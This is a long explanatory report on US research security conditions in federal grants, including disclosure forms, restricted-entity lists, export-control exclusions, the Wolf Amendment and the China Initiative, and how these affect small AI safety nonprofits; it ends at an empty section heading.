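# Research Security Rules and Foreign-Collaboration Restrictions in Government AI Research Grants

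## How research security rules attach to a government grant

Governments use the term "research security" for measures meant to stop foreign governments from misappropriating publicly funded research or covertly influencing it. Many of these measures are grant conditions, which can require researchers to disclose their foreign ties, disqualify those with certain affiliations, and limit or bar funding for partners abroad. Most of these conditions apply regardless of field, so a project on language model safety is subject to much the same terms as one on batteries.

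In the United States, research security conditions attach to federal awards, meaning grants and cooperative agreements. Procurement contracts, which agencies use to buy goods or services for themselves, follow other rules. The Office of Management and Budget (the president's budget office) issues the common rulebook for awards, called the Uniform Guidance. Its official online text, eCFR's *2 CFR Part 200* (2026), describes a grant as a transfer of something of value to carry out a public purpose. A cooperative agreement differs only in that the agency takes a substantial part in the work. In May 2026 the budget office and 41 other agencies proposed amendments to many of the rulebook's provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026).

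### One grant, from call to report

Suppose a nonprofit laboratory in California with fifteen employees wants a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large federal funder of basic research, to study how language models deceive their users. The laboratory wants a university in Toronto to run some of the experiments.

The process starts with a call for applications, which the Uniform Guidance terms a notice of funding opportunity. The agency states who may apply, what an application must contain and which risks it will weigh. A security rule can apply at this stage by excluding a class of applicants or by announcing a certification that every applicant will have to sign. Calls should normally stay open for at least 60 days, which may be all the time the laboratory has to find out whether one of its partners is a problem.

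Most of the disclosure duties apply at the next stage, the proposal. The laboratory names its senior/key personnel, the people who will contribute substantially to the research. This group is wider than the principal investigator (the scientist in charge) and any co-investigators. According to the law firm Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, it generally includes anyone whom an approved NSF proposal identifies as senior/key personnel or whose résumé is submitted with it. Each of them submits a biographical sketch and a form for current and pending (other) support, which lists all the resources, foreign or domestic, that support that person's research. By February 2026, six large funders, including NSF, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had adopted common versions of these forms, according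 to the Association of American Universities' *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026). NSF also expects senior/key personnel to have taken research security training within the twelve months before they submit. They must also certify that they do not belong to a malign foreign talent recruitment program, a recruitment scheme tied to a country of concern that carries obligations US law defines as improper.

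An administrator with the power to bind the laboratory signs for the organization. The signature can expose the organization to liability under the False Claims Act, which makes recipients owe up to triple damages if they knowingly make false statements to obtain federal money. Steptoe points out that "knowingly" includes recklessness, so an organization that signs without checking can still be liable.

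The agency then reviews the proposal for merit and for risk. Merit review picks the applicants most likely to deliver results. The risk review in the Uniform Guidance covers finances, management systems, past performance, audit findings, and the ability to comply with requirements. It does not list foreign ties as a factor, and agencies have built separate security reviews to look for them. The Department of Defense adopted one for fundamental research in July 2023. NSF followed with a pilot called TRUST, which put quantum-related proposals through an extra check after peer reviewers had ranked them highly.

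A flag at this stage does not usually mean a refusal. Tam Dao, who heads research security at Rice University, told Physics Today that flags are common and that the researcher can either accept mitigation or forgo the money (*US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security*, 2025). Mitigation might mean taking more training, dropping one collaboration, turning down foreign travel money, or meeting with the agency's counterintelligence staff. Dao thinks the agencies want to "get to 'yes.'" But the process takes time, and Sophia Economou, who directs a quantum center at Virginia Tech, worried in the same article that delays would create funding gaps and hurt younger faculty most.

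If the agency approves the proposal, it issues an award whose terms include what the Uniform Guidance calls national policy requirements. These duties come from statutes, executive orders, other presidential directives or regulations, and are not specific to any one program. Through these terms, a new ban from Congress or the White House applies even to a fifteen-person laboratory that had no part in negotiating it. The agency can also add conditions for a single recipient, such as closer monitoring or prior approval for certain steps, but it must explain why it added them and what the recipient has to do to get them lifted.

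The Toronto university gets its share through a subaward, which is part of an award that the main recipient passes to another organization to carry out some of the work. If the laboratory rents computing time from a vendor, it does so under an ordinary contract, not a subaward. The terms of the award also apply to the subrecipient unless the award or the regulations provide otherwise. eCFR's *2 CFR Part 200 Subpart D* (2026) also requires the laboratory to include the dates, the amounts and a description of the project in the subaward agreement. A security rule can therefore bind the foreign partner to the same terms as the laboratory or forbid the subaward outright, as NIH did with foreign partners in 2025.

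Research security duties continue throughout the award. Agencies may require new certifications every year. According to Marshall University's *NSF Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program (MFTRP) Certification Requirements*, principal investigators and co-investigators on NSF awards made since 20 May 2024 must certify annually that they are not participating in a malign foreign talent recruitment program. An agency may also redo its risk assessment at any time during the award and change the terms. For example, if the laboratory's director accepts a visiting post in Shanghai in the second year, the agency may reassess the award even if the first-year form was accurate.

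### Four things a rule can look at

A security rule can depend on a person's nationality, on who employs or supports that person, on whom the person works with, or on where the money and the work go. One of these often applies without the others. Suppose a laboratory's best engineer is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, its director is an American with an unpaid visiting post at a university in Beijing, and another American on the staff writes papers with a friend at that university. Some of the laboratory's grant money and work also goes to Toronto.

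Most US grant rules do not apply to the engineer. They do apply to the director, who must disclose the post even though it is unpaid, and may have to give it up if the university is on a restricted list. They increasingly apply to the co-author as well. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* reports that the policy NSF announced in July 2026 covers collaborations, appointments and research support. The Uniform Guidance counts an organization as foreign if it is located outside the United States and subject to another country's laws, "irrespective of the citizenship of project staff". A Toronto institute is therefore foreign even if all its staff are American.

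Some spending rules restrict purchases rather than partnerships. Recipients may not spend grant money on telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and by accepting a grant they certify that they will comply.

An NSF spokesperson told Physics Today that the TRUST process "has no implications for the nationality" of the people on a funded quantum project. The same article describes a law that bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who lack US resident status from working at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. Around 60 people, mostly from China, lost access to the Lawrence Livermore campus in February 2025. That law restricts who may enter a workplace and is not a grant condition. But nationality may also affect funding. A 2021 defense act denies federal microelectronics money to any "foreign entity of concern", which, according to AAU, includes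 nationals of certain countries.

Even without mentioning citizenship, a rule about affiliations will raise more questions for scientists who trained in China, because they are more likely than most to have former students, co-authors and old employers there. Some faculty members of Chinese origin told Physics Today that they had stopped applying for federal grants, and one physicist no longer publishes with anyone who lists an affiliation in China. These anecdotes do not show how common such decisions are.

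In research security law, "country of concern" chiefly means China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the exact list depends on the statute, so a recipient has to look up the definition that goes with each rule. The amendments proposed in May 2026 would instead restrict collaboration with a "covered foreign country", which would include any "foreign adversary" or "country of particular concern", according to Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework* (2026).

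### Where nationality does count

The engineer's nationality matters most in visa decisions, which determine whether the engineer can be in California, and in export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export rules for civilian technology that also has military uses. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2026), showing the engineer controlled source code on a screen or explaining controlled technology aloud counts as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even if nothing leaves the United States. Whether this "deemed export" needs a license depends on the technology and the country. According to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*, the rule does not apply to US permanent residents or people protected under immigration law, so a green card would exempt the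 engineer.

Most academic work never reaches this stage because fundamental research is excluded. The regulation defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology and software that come out of such research, and that the researchers intend to publish, are not subject to the export rules. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, this holds even if no journal ever accepts the paper.

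The exclusion covers the results of research but not its inputs, so controlled technology that a company lends to the project stays controlled. It also depends on openness, and a result that the researchers decide to withhold can come under the export rules. AI safety work is somewhat unusual in this respect, because a team that finds a way to make a model do something dangerous may have good reasons not to publish the method. The team would not necessarily need a license, but it would have to check, and the engineer's citizenship would become relevant.

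Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in *Fundamental Research Exclusion Exemption*, tells its staff that they also lose the exclusion if they let a sponsor approve their publications or accept limits on the citizenship of the team. The regulation is a little more lenient with government-funded work. Results under specific security controls still qualify once the researchers have satisfied the controls and are free to publish. Even so, a funder that barred foreign citizens from a project could subject previously excluded work to deemed-export rules. A university therefore has reason to refuse such a clause even if the clause would exclude none of its employees.

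Governments use grant conditions in large part because they apply to open, publishable research that export controls do not cover. NSF mostly funds this kind of work, known as fundamental research, and the Department of Defense's 2023 review policy also applies to it.

### The lists

Many rules on affiliation and collaboration depend on a restricted-entity list, a US government list of organizations subject to restrictions. Three come up repeatedly.

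| List | Who keeps it | Who is on it | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce Department (BIS) | Companies, research institutions, government bodies and individuals, in many countries | Export licensing: it tells exporters when they need a license to supply the listed party |
| Section 1260H list | Department of War (until September 2025, the Department of Defense) | Chinese military companies operating directly or indirectly in the United States | Identifying those companies each year; a later law barred the department from contracting with them |
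| Section 1286 list | Department of War | Foreign academic institutions and talent programs that the department regards as threats to national security | Protecting academic researchers in defense-related fields from undue influence |

The lists are named after the sections of the annual defense acts that created them, Section 1260H of the act for fiscal year 2021 and Section 1286 of the act for fiscal year 2019. Only the 1286 list focused on academic research from the start.

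Under export law alone, an American professor can usually write a paper with a colleague at a university on the Entity List, provided the work is fundamental research and no controlled technology changes hands. The listing creates a duty to get a license for controlled goods and know-how, which do not include a published theorem. NSF and the Department of War have moved to use the same list as a ground for refusing funding, an effect it does not have under export law. The University of California, San Francisco, tells researchers in its guidance that the lists come from different laws with different purposes, but that research sponsors may still base further restrictions on them. NSF's July 2026 letter names twelve such lists.

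### Why AI safety organizations are exposed

AI safety organizations, many of them small nonprofits that study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm, are poorly equipped to comply with these rules, which took shape around large universities. Roughly 400 of those universities receive more than $50 million a year in federal money and must set up research security offices. Even so, an administrator at one large public university told Physics Today that compliance is "complicated" and that the cost is a worry. A nonprofit may have one person handling grants, payroll and visas. Its staff often come from many countries, which raises export and visa questions even where the grant rules do not depend on nationality. It may have a sister organization in London or Toronto that shares its name and research agenda but counts as a foreign organization under the grant. Some of these groups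 also seek out Chinese researchers because they think both countries face the same dangers from AI. Such organizations can easily omit something from a disclosure by mistake. Michael Shannon of IPTalons, a company that sells research security services and so has a financial interest in the answer, estimates that 95% of US-funded researchers have international connections and that 75 to 80% of those have failed to report something, mostly through paperwork errors that they can correct.

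## 1985 to 2021: open research, the Wolf Amendment and the China Initiative

The fundamental research exclusion, which keeps most academic work outside US export controls, grew out of a dispute in the early 1980s over Soviet access to American science. Physics Today reported in 1987 that the government had used export rules and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. Several professional societies protested, and a few resorted to a kind of self-censorship.

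In 1982 the Department of Defense and NSF sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of technology transfer to the Soviet Union, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's panel concluded that a significant amount of US technology had reached the Soviet Union by many routes, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. President Reagan's administration relied on this finding in September 1985 when it issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research of this kind, the agency is supposed to classify it, and the directive has no middle category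 for research that is unclassified but too sensitive to share.

The other half of the argument was that broad controls could do more damage than the leaks, because American science, and the military and economic strength that rests on it, depends on the free exchange of ideas. When the White House announced the policy, it acknowledged a widespread concern that efforts to keep technology from adversaries could restrain this exchange. But it also warned in the directive that "a more significant problem may well develop" as government, universities and industry worked together more closely.

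NSDD-189's protection had limits. Agencies could review research in progress for classification, which Physics Today called a loophole, and Congress could impose restrictions by statute, as it did in 2011. The directive also covers only the results of research. It does not allow scientists to hide a second job or a foreign grant from a funder, and such concealment became the government's main complaint in 2018.

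### The Wolf Amendment

Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia, chaired the House subcommittee that wrote NASA's budget. In 2011 he used that year's spending law to bar NASA from working bilaterally with China. Such a restriction lapses unless Congress renews it, and Congress has kept doing so, most recently in January 2026, according to Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*.

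The Wolf Amendment bars NASA from spending its funds on any policy, program, order or contract that involves working "bilaterally in any way with China or any Chinese-owned company" (quoted in the law firm Ropes & Gray's *U.S. House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement*, 2026). The ban also applies to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and by 2019 the text also named the National Space Council (The Space Review, *Defanging the Wolf Amendment*). It does not cover NSF, NIH or the Department of Energy. A professor who applied machine learning to satellite images with NASA money therefore could not have a Chinese partner, while a colleague doing similar work with NSF money could.

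The Wolf Amendment restricts only bilateral dealings, so a NASA-funded scientist may still join a project that includes Chinese institutions if other countries really take part. Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL* allows its researchers to invite a speaker from a Chinese state laboratory to a conference that NASA partly funds, provided the conference is multilateral and takes place away from NASA's facilities. Caltech staff may not then meet the Chinese visitors without someone from a third country present, because that meeting would be bilateral. Supporters of the amendment say it was deliberately limited to bilateral dealings, which leaves the United States free to work with its other partners in space.

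NASA passes the restriction on to grant recipients by having them promise, when they submit a proposal, not to collaborate bilaterally with China, either directly or through a subrecipient, even if no money changes hands. It was less clear whether "China or any Chinese-owned company" included Chinese universities. NASA first wrote that it did in its February 2021 guidebook for proposers, but Ropes & Gray argue that the statute's wording does not directly support this reading. In practice, whether the rule applies depends on a researcher's affiliation. Under Caltech's guidance, a visiting postdoctoral researcher who also holds a faculty post in China may not work on a NASA-funded project.

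The ban does not apply if Congress authorizes an activity in a later law or if the activity passes a certification process that involves the FBI. The certification must establish that the activity carries no risk of passing sensitive technology or data to China and involves no knowing contact with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. NASA used this process in 2019, according to *Bad Idea*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS. China's space agency supplied the planned time and place of its Chang'e 4 landing on the far side of the moon, NASA observed the lander and shared the images, and both agencies agreed to publish any significant findings.

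CSIS calls this the first major act of cooperation between the two agencies in eight years and blames the amendment for the gap. An analysis quoted in Zhang (2026), *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, similarly argues that the paperwork for exceptions "heavily discourages NASA leadership from proposing US-China projects". The available count is consistent with this. In May 2026, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) reported in *Research Security for America's Future in Space* that it had found fewer than 50 certifications in the amendment's history, including those for conferences and meetings. But the committee took the number as a sign that researchers were working with China without asking. Both explanations could be true. The count does not measure how many useful projects NASA staff never proposed, so the claim about deterrence rests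 mostly on the judgment of people who know the agency.

CSIS also argues that exclusion did nothing for human rights and pushed China to build its own space station. The human rights claim seems right, at least by Wolf's own standard of visible improvement. The space station claim is harder to establish, because China might have wanted its own station anyway. In 2026 the White House budget office, evidently not persuaded by the critics, cited the amendment as a precedent for a much wider ban.

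### From 2018: inquiries and prosecutions

By the 2010s the United States and China were each other's largest research partners, under a 1979 cooperation agreement. China was also recruiting scientists abroad through schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program. Some participants kept their American jobs and took on a second laboratory, salary or grant in China.

On 20 August 2018 the director of NIH, Francis Collins, wrote to US universities asking them to look into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. NIH then contacted universities about individual grantees. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) count at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions in cases disclosed by July 2021. About 90% of the cases involved money or activities in China, and most concerned a failure to report foreign resources in a federal grant application.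 Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs, and a few faced criminal investigation.

The Justice Department launched its China Initiative in November 2018. Attorney General Jeff Sessions presented it as a response to rapidly growing Chinese economic espionage, but only a small share of the resulting cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, according to *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025). Many instead involved academics who had not disclosed Chinese affiliations or income while they held federal grants. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at 77 cases, including defendants outside universities. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and criminally charged two dozen.

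The outcomes of the academic cases varied a lot. Three of the best known are these:

- Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the defendant in a case built on the Wolf Amendment. Prosecutors charged him in 2020 with hiding his post at a Beijing university from NASA. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him, finding that the government had not shown an intent to defraud NASA.
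- Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, had a paid role at a university in Wuhan. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to federal officials about his involvement in the Thousand Talents Program and of tax offenses connected with his Chinese income. He avoided a further prison term and served six months of home confinement.
- Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was arrested in January 2021 over alleged failures to disclose Chinese ties. MIT closed his laboratory and his research group dispersed. A year later prosecutors dropped all the charges.

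Chen's case also raised the question of whether the collaboration with a university in Shenzhen was Chen's or MIT's. The university had agreed to pay MIT $25 million over five years for a joint engineering institute, with Chen as its first MIT director. BloombergQuint's *Anti-Asian Atmosphere Chills Chinese Scientists Working in U.S* reported that MIT's president publicly called this a departmental arrangement, not Chen's own.

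The Justice Department ended the initiative as a named program on 23 February 2022 and folded its work into a broader strategy against threats from foreign states. The NIH inquiries continued. Six years after they began, the agency's next permanent director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American, Asian immigrant and Asian colleagues, who might feel targeted. *Pandora's Box*, an article on politics in health research, quotes her statement and adds that some of the scientists it describes were unconvinced.

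NSF had meanwhile sought advice from JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, often on classified matters. In its December 2019 report, *Fundamental Research Security*, JASON concluded that there were real problems with foreign influence but that their scale was poorly understood. It recommended treating a failure to disclose foreign commitments as a breach of research integrity, to be handled much as universities and funders handle other misconduct. It also advised NSF to reaffirm NSDD-189 and avoid new categories of controlled but unclassified research. These recommendations reconcile openness with security fairly well, because scientists can share their results with anyone as long as they tell the funder whom they work for. A presidential memorandum of January 2021, NSPM-33, made disclosure a common policy across agencies.

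### The case for enforcement

The government may have had good reason to act despite its poor record in court. Supporters of enforcement worry mainly about ordinary collaboration, and much less about stolen blueprints. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that China obtains valuable knowledge openly, through partnerships that American taxpayers help to fund. Chinese policy deliberately links civilian and military research, so knowledge shared with a civilian co-author may reach a weapons program. Publishing the results in a journal does little to address this concern, because collaborators also learn techniques, failed approaches and unpublished plans from each other.

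Disclosure matters even without a military link. A funder that does not know about a scientist's second laboratory cannot judge whether it is paying for the same work twice, whether the scientist has time for the project, or whether someone else has a claim on the results. Wolf's foreword to the committee's report raises a related concern about fairness. He thought it wrong to spend billions on research to keep the country competitive and then see the results go to a government he believed might use them against the United States.

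The committee's most concrete example is the University of Delaware, which reached a civil settlement with the Justice Department in December 2024 over a 2020 NASA grant. The university had allegedly failed to disclose that a professor on the grant, Xiao-Hai Yan, worked for a Chinese university, belonged to a Chinese talent program and received money from China's main science foundation. Yan worked on deep learning and satellite radar imaging. According to the committee, he was also the scientific lead for China's first low-cost small satellite with imaging radar, and the two jobs appear to have overlapped. A settlement is not a finding of guilt, and the committee has not shown that anything from the NASA project ended up in the satellite, but a funder would want to know about such a conflict before making an award.

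The committee's broader evidence is weaker. It searched ten years of publications and found more than 2,000 that looked relevant, but some had only used NASA's open data. It says hundreds of them point to actual or potential violations and need further investigation. Ropes & Gray notes an innocent explanation that the committee did not examine. A postdoctoral researcher may do the work in the United States, take a job in China, and then list both affiliations when the paper comes out. A scientist may also have a Chinese collaboration that is separate from a part-time NASA project.

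Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, makes the opposing case in *The China Initiative must end*. He found "scant evidence" that the illegal activity uncovered justified the cost of the initiative, and very little evidence, if any, that trade secrets had reached China. That is a serious objection to a program announced as a fight against espionage. It is a weaker objection to the worry about know-how, since most of what a university scientist knows was never a trade secret and passing it on is usually not a crime. Nobody has measured how much know-how moved, or how much the investigations reduced the flow, so the benefits of enforcement remain largely a matter of judgment.

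### What the investigations did to research

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Of the 445 respondents who planned to avoid federal grants, 84% said one reason was fear of legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66% said they worried that Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion. Engineering and computer science faculty were much more likely than others to consider giving up on federal grants.

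These percentages probably overstate the problem. The researchers ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's case, and couldn't draw a random sample because they had no list of the whole population. They warn that the selection of respondents and respondents' wish to give acceptable answers would exaggerate the initiative's effects. The survey also coincided with a rise in anti-Asian hostility during the pandemic, and 65% of respondents named hate and violence as a reason for feeling unsafe. The survey is good evidence that many scientists were afraid, but it doesn't show how many acted on that fear.

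The same team used the affiliations on scientists' papers to estimate departures, and identified 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States and moved abroad between 2010 and 2021. Annual departures rose from 900 to 2,621, and Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the published study, reports a 75% increase after the China Initiative began. But departures were already rising before 2018, as China offered more money and better laboratories, so the initiative cannot account for all of the increase.

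To separate the effect of the investigations from trends like this, Jia and colleagues compared US life scientists before and after 2018. They compared 35,140 who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had foreign co-authors, but none in China. If both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any gap that opened after 2018 is an effect of the new climate. In the PubMed database, the scientists with Chinese co-authors published about 2% fewer papers than expected, and their papers received about 10% fewer citations.

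The gap appeared in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money or on Chinese partners. This counts against the pandemic as an alternative explanation, although it may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries. The citation result is harder to interpret, because the data cannot show whether the papers became worse or other scientists became reluctant to cite them. The study measures the effect on everyone with past Chinese co-authors, most of whom NIH never investigated. Scientists at universities with publicly known investigations did no worse than those elsewhere, which suggests that the fear spread well beyond the places where NIH had found a case.

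Funding seems to have been affected as well. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a similar design across science and engineering. They compared 6,926 scientists who had repeatedly published with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 matched scientists whose foreign co-authors were elsewhere. After 2019 the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second. Many moved to new topics, which reduced the loss for some, but not for scientists of Asian descent or those in the most sensitive fields. The data cover only grants received, so they can't show whether agencies rejected more proposals or scientists submitted fewer. The survey makes the second explanation plausible, and probably both played a part.

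Researchers disagree about how much scientists in China were affected. Aghion and colleagues compared 23,662 researchers there who had relied on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied on European ones. After 2018, the first group's citations fell by about 6% and its papers in top journals by about 9%. By a rough calculation, the lost collaborations reduced China's total publications by 4% but its publications in top journals by some 20%. Flynn and colleagues found little or no decline among researchers in China who had depended on American science. The results may differ partly because Flynn and colleagues measured dependence by whose papers a researcher cited, and losing a co-author harms a researcher more than losing contact with a body of research.

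Flynn and colleagues also estimate that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8 to 11% less productive, and that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programs. Many of these changes began around 2016, two years before the NIH letters and the China Initiative, and they also affected people with no professional ties to China. The team infers ethnicity from names, which is error-prone, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to investigations. They argue that scientists were responding to a general sense of hostility. If they are right, ending a program does not necessarily undo its effects.

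If the aim was to reduce collaboration in sensitive fields, the evidence of success is also weak. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) examined China's international collaborations by field and found declines in psychology, nursing and dentistry, but none in computer science, materials science, physics or engineering. The overall decline was also due more to growth in purely domestic Chinese research than to any drop in joint work. But these figures cover China's partners in all countries, and Aghion and colleagues show that the American share of co-authors on Chinese papers fell sharply from 2018 while the European share kept rising. Some of the collaboration that the United States discouraged may have moved to Europe.

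## 2021 to 2024: NSPM-33 and what researchers must disclose

In January 2021 the US government made disclosure a general condition of federal research money. Congress first enacted Section 223 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021. About two weeks later, in the last days of his first term, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33). Recipients mostly encounter the two as a single set of forms, but they differ in scope and legal force.

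The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum* (NSPM-33) keeps the premise of NSDD-189, the 1985 openness policy, that American science benefits from being open. It adds that some governments, including China's, exploit this openness without reciprocating. It therefore requires people with significant influence over federally funded research to tell the funder about their other commitments. The requirement covers conflicts of interest, where a scientist's finances could affect the research, and conflicts of commitment, where a scientist owes conflicting duties to different employers or other bodies. For example, a scientist has a conflict of commitment if they have two full-time laboratories, or if they have a foreign contract that forbids them from mentioning it to an American employer.

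The memorandum told agencies to collect four kinds of information: employment and affiliations, other support for research, participation in programs sponsored by foreign governments, and positions or appointments. Principal investigators, other senior/key personnel, officials who run grant programs, and researchers at government laboratories must disclose all four. Peer reviewers and advisory panel members may leave out their research support. An AI safety researcher who only reviews proposals for NSF would have to disclose a post at a foreign university but not a foundation grant.

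Agencies had twelve months to set their policies. The White House also told them to standardize forms and definitions as far as practicable, collect updates at least once a year, and give people a reasonable way to correct mistakes.

Section 223 is narrower than NSPM-33. Its codified text covers only research support, which excludes purely honorary titles that bring no resources (FindLaw, 2024). It applies to research grants and contracts from every agency that spends more than $100 million a year on outside research. Each covered person must disclose the amount, type and source of all current and expected support, certify that the disclosure is complete, and agree to update it when the agency asks. A president could withdraw NSPM-33, but agencies would still have to collect this information until Congress repealed the statute.

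### From the memorandum to common forms

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published guidance for agencies on 4 January 2022, shortly before their twelve-month deadline. According to COGR, an association of research universities, the guidance covered disclosure, penalties, the sharing of information about violators, and security programs at large institutions. NSF then drafted common forms on behalf of the agencies. *Request for Comment regarding Common Disclosure Forms for the Biographical Sketch* reports that NSF received 100 comments on the first draft. The final forms appeared on 1 November 2023, according to COGR's *Quick Reference Table of Current & Upcoming Federal Research Security Requirements* (2025), and in February 2024 the White House science office told agencies to use them.

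Adoption took another two years. NIH (2025) announced that it would switch to the forms for applications due on or after 25 January 2026. According to Harvard Medical School's *Biographical Sketch, Current & Pending (Other) Support, and NIH Biographical Sketch Supplement*, NIH then allowed a grace period that ended on 7 May. Requirements still differ somewhat among the six large funders that use the forms.

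| Agency | Forms in 2026 | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | Common forms with each proposal | Recipients keep the contracts behind their entries and produce them on request |
| NIH | Common forms, mandatory since 8 May 2026 | The support form usually comes after the proposal stage, with copies of relevant foreign contracts |
| Department of Energy | Common forms for calls published since 1 January 2026 | Some applicants file a further disclosure of foreign connections |
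| NASA | NASA's own version of the common forms | Since 1 September 2026, applicants must generate them in SciENcv, a government online tool |
| Department of War | Common forms | Details depend on the component and the call |
| Department of Agriculture | Common forms | Applicants follow the instructions in the call |

CU Anschutz's *NASA Requires SciENcv Disclosure Forms Beginning September 1, 2026* (2026) gives the NASA deadline, and WashU's *Other Support* describes the extra Energy Department disclosure. Department of War applicants have to read each call closely. As of September 2025, COGR found that DARPA, the department's advanced research agency, used NSF's version of the forms, while other components had their own instructions.

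The forms may change again soon. Their approval under federal paperwork law ran to 31 October 2026, and NSF announced plans to renew them for up to three years in a notice listed in PolicyRisk's *NSF Renews Postdoc Fellowship Application Forms for Three Years* (2026). NSF is also replacing the policy guide for its proposals and awards. Comments on the second draft closed on 27 November 2026, according to FASEB's *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026).

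### What goes on the forms

The biographical sketch shows whether a person is qualified to do the work. The current and pending support form shows whether they have time for it and whether someone else is already paying for the same research. Senior/key personnel, who usually do not include graduate students, complete both forms. Neither form has a page limit, and neither should include personal details such as home addresses or marital status.

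The first lines of the sketch, in OMB.report's *Biographical Sketch Common Form*, are for the person's name, job title, main employer and a persistent identifier, which is a permanent number that distinguishes researchers with similar names. Three longer lists follow:

- **Professional preparation** covers degrees and all postdoctoral and fellowship training, with the organization, its location, the dates and the field. It has no cutoff date, so a fellowship from fifteen years ago still belongs there.
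- **Appointments and positions** covers any titled academic, professional or institutional post. Unpaid, part-time, visiting and honorary posts all count. For posts outside the main employer, the list goes back three years from the application.
- **Products** covers publications and other work that shows the person can do the project. Software, datasets and models qualify, which suits AI researchers who publish little in journals.

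The support form has two parts, the first of which covers proposals and active projects. NIH's *Current and Pending (Other) Support Common Form* includes support from governments, companies, foundations, nonprofits and the researcher's own employer, if the employer sets the money aside for a specific project. For each project, the researcher gives the title, funder, main place of work, dates and total amount, including overhead. The researcher also estimates the time involved in person-months (months of full-time work), even if that time is unpaid, and describes any overlap with the new proposal. The researcher lists the new proposal as pending.

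Researchers must list consulting in the same part of the form if it involves doing research, or if it is related to their own research and could affect funding, time commitments or scientific integrity. Someone whom an AI company pays to look for dangerous behavior in its models is probably doing research and should list the work. Researchers must also list any consulting contract that requires them to hide the relationship, however short the job is. An ordinary confidentiality clause about a model's inner workings does not seem to trigger this rule, since the researcher can still tell the funder who the client is.

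The second part is for in-kind contributions, meaning help other than cash, such as equipment, laboratory space, data, services or the work of someone else's staff. Researchers list a contribution here if it is worth at least $5,000 and takes up some of their time. If it is for the proposed project, they list it instead in a separate part of the proposal called Facilities, Equipment and Other Resources, according to NSF's *Required Disclosures in NSF Proposals and Awards* (2024). The same split applies to visiting staff. If a foreign university pays for a doctoral student to spend a year at the laboratory, the researcher lists the student under facilities if the student works on the proposed project, or on the support form if the student works on something else and takes up the researcher's time.

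Researchers can easily overlook travel and startup companies when filling out the support form. They must list research travel that an outside body pays for if it involves a time commitment, and the University of Washington's *Current and Pending (Other) Support* tells them to report it regardless of its value. They must also list a startup company unless it is based on intellectual property licensed from their own organization.

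Researchers must disclose their current participation in programs sponsored by foreign governments, any pending applications to them, and the associated contracts. They must also disclose money that a talent recruitment program pays through an intermediary, even if they never joined the program.

NIH asks for copies of contracts for any foreign appointment or job connected to an entry on the support form, with translations if they are not in English. NSF doesn't routinely collect these, but its *Important Notice No. 149* (2025) has required recipients since 2 December 2025 to keep contracts and agreements for foreign posts and for everything else on the support form. NSF reserves the right to ask for them and to use analytical tools to look for information that senior/key personnel have left out.

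NSF does not require researchers to disclose support that has ended, salary from their home organization, teaching, or conference travel paid for by someone else. They also need not disclose prizes, training awards, honoraria for distinction, mentoring outside their own research, or shared facilities that are broadly available.

Unrestricted gifts are also exempt. A gift can be equipment time, research data or nearly anything else of value, provided the giver expects nothing in return. Neither form has a separate entry for co-authorship with a foreign scientist. A co-authored paper may appear among the researcher's products, but the researcher has to report the collaboration as support only if it brings resources.

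### One researcher's forms

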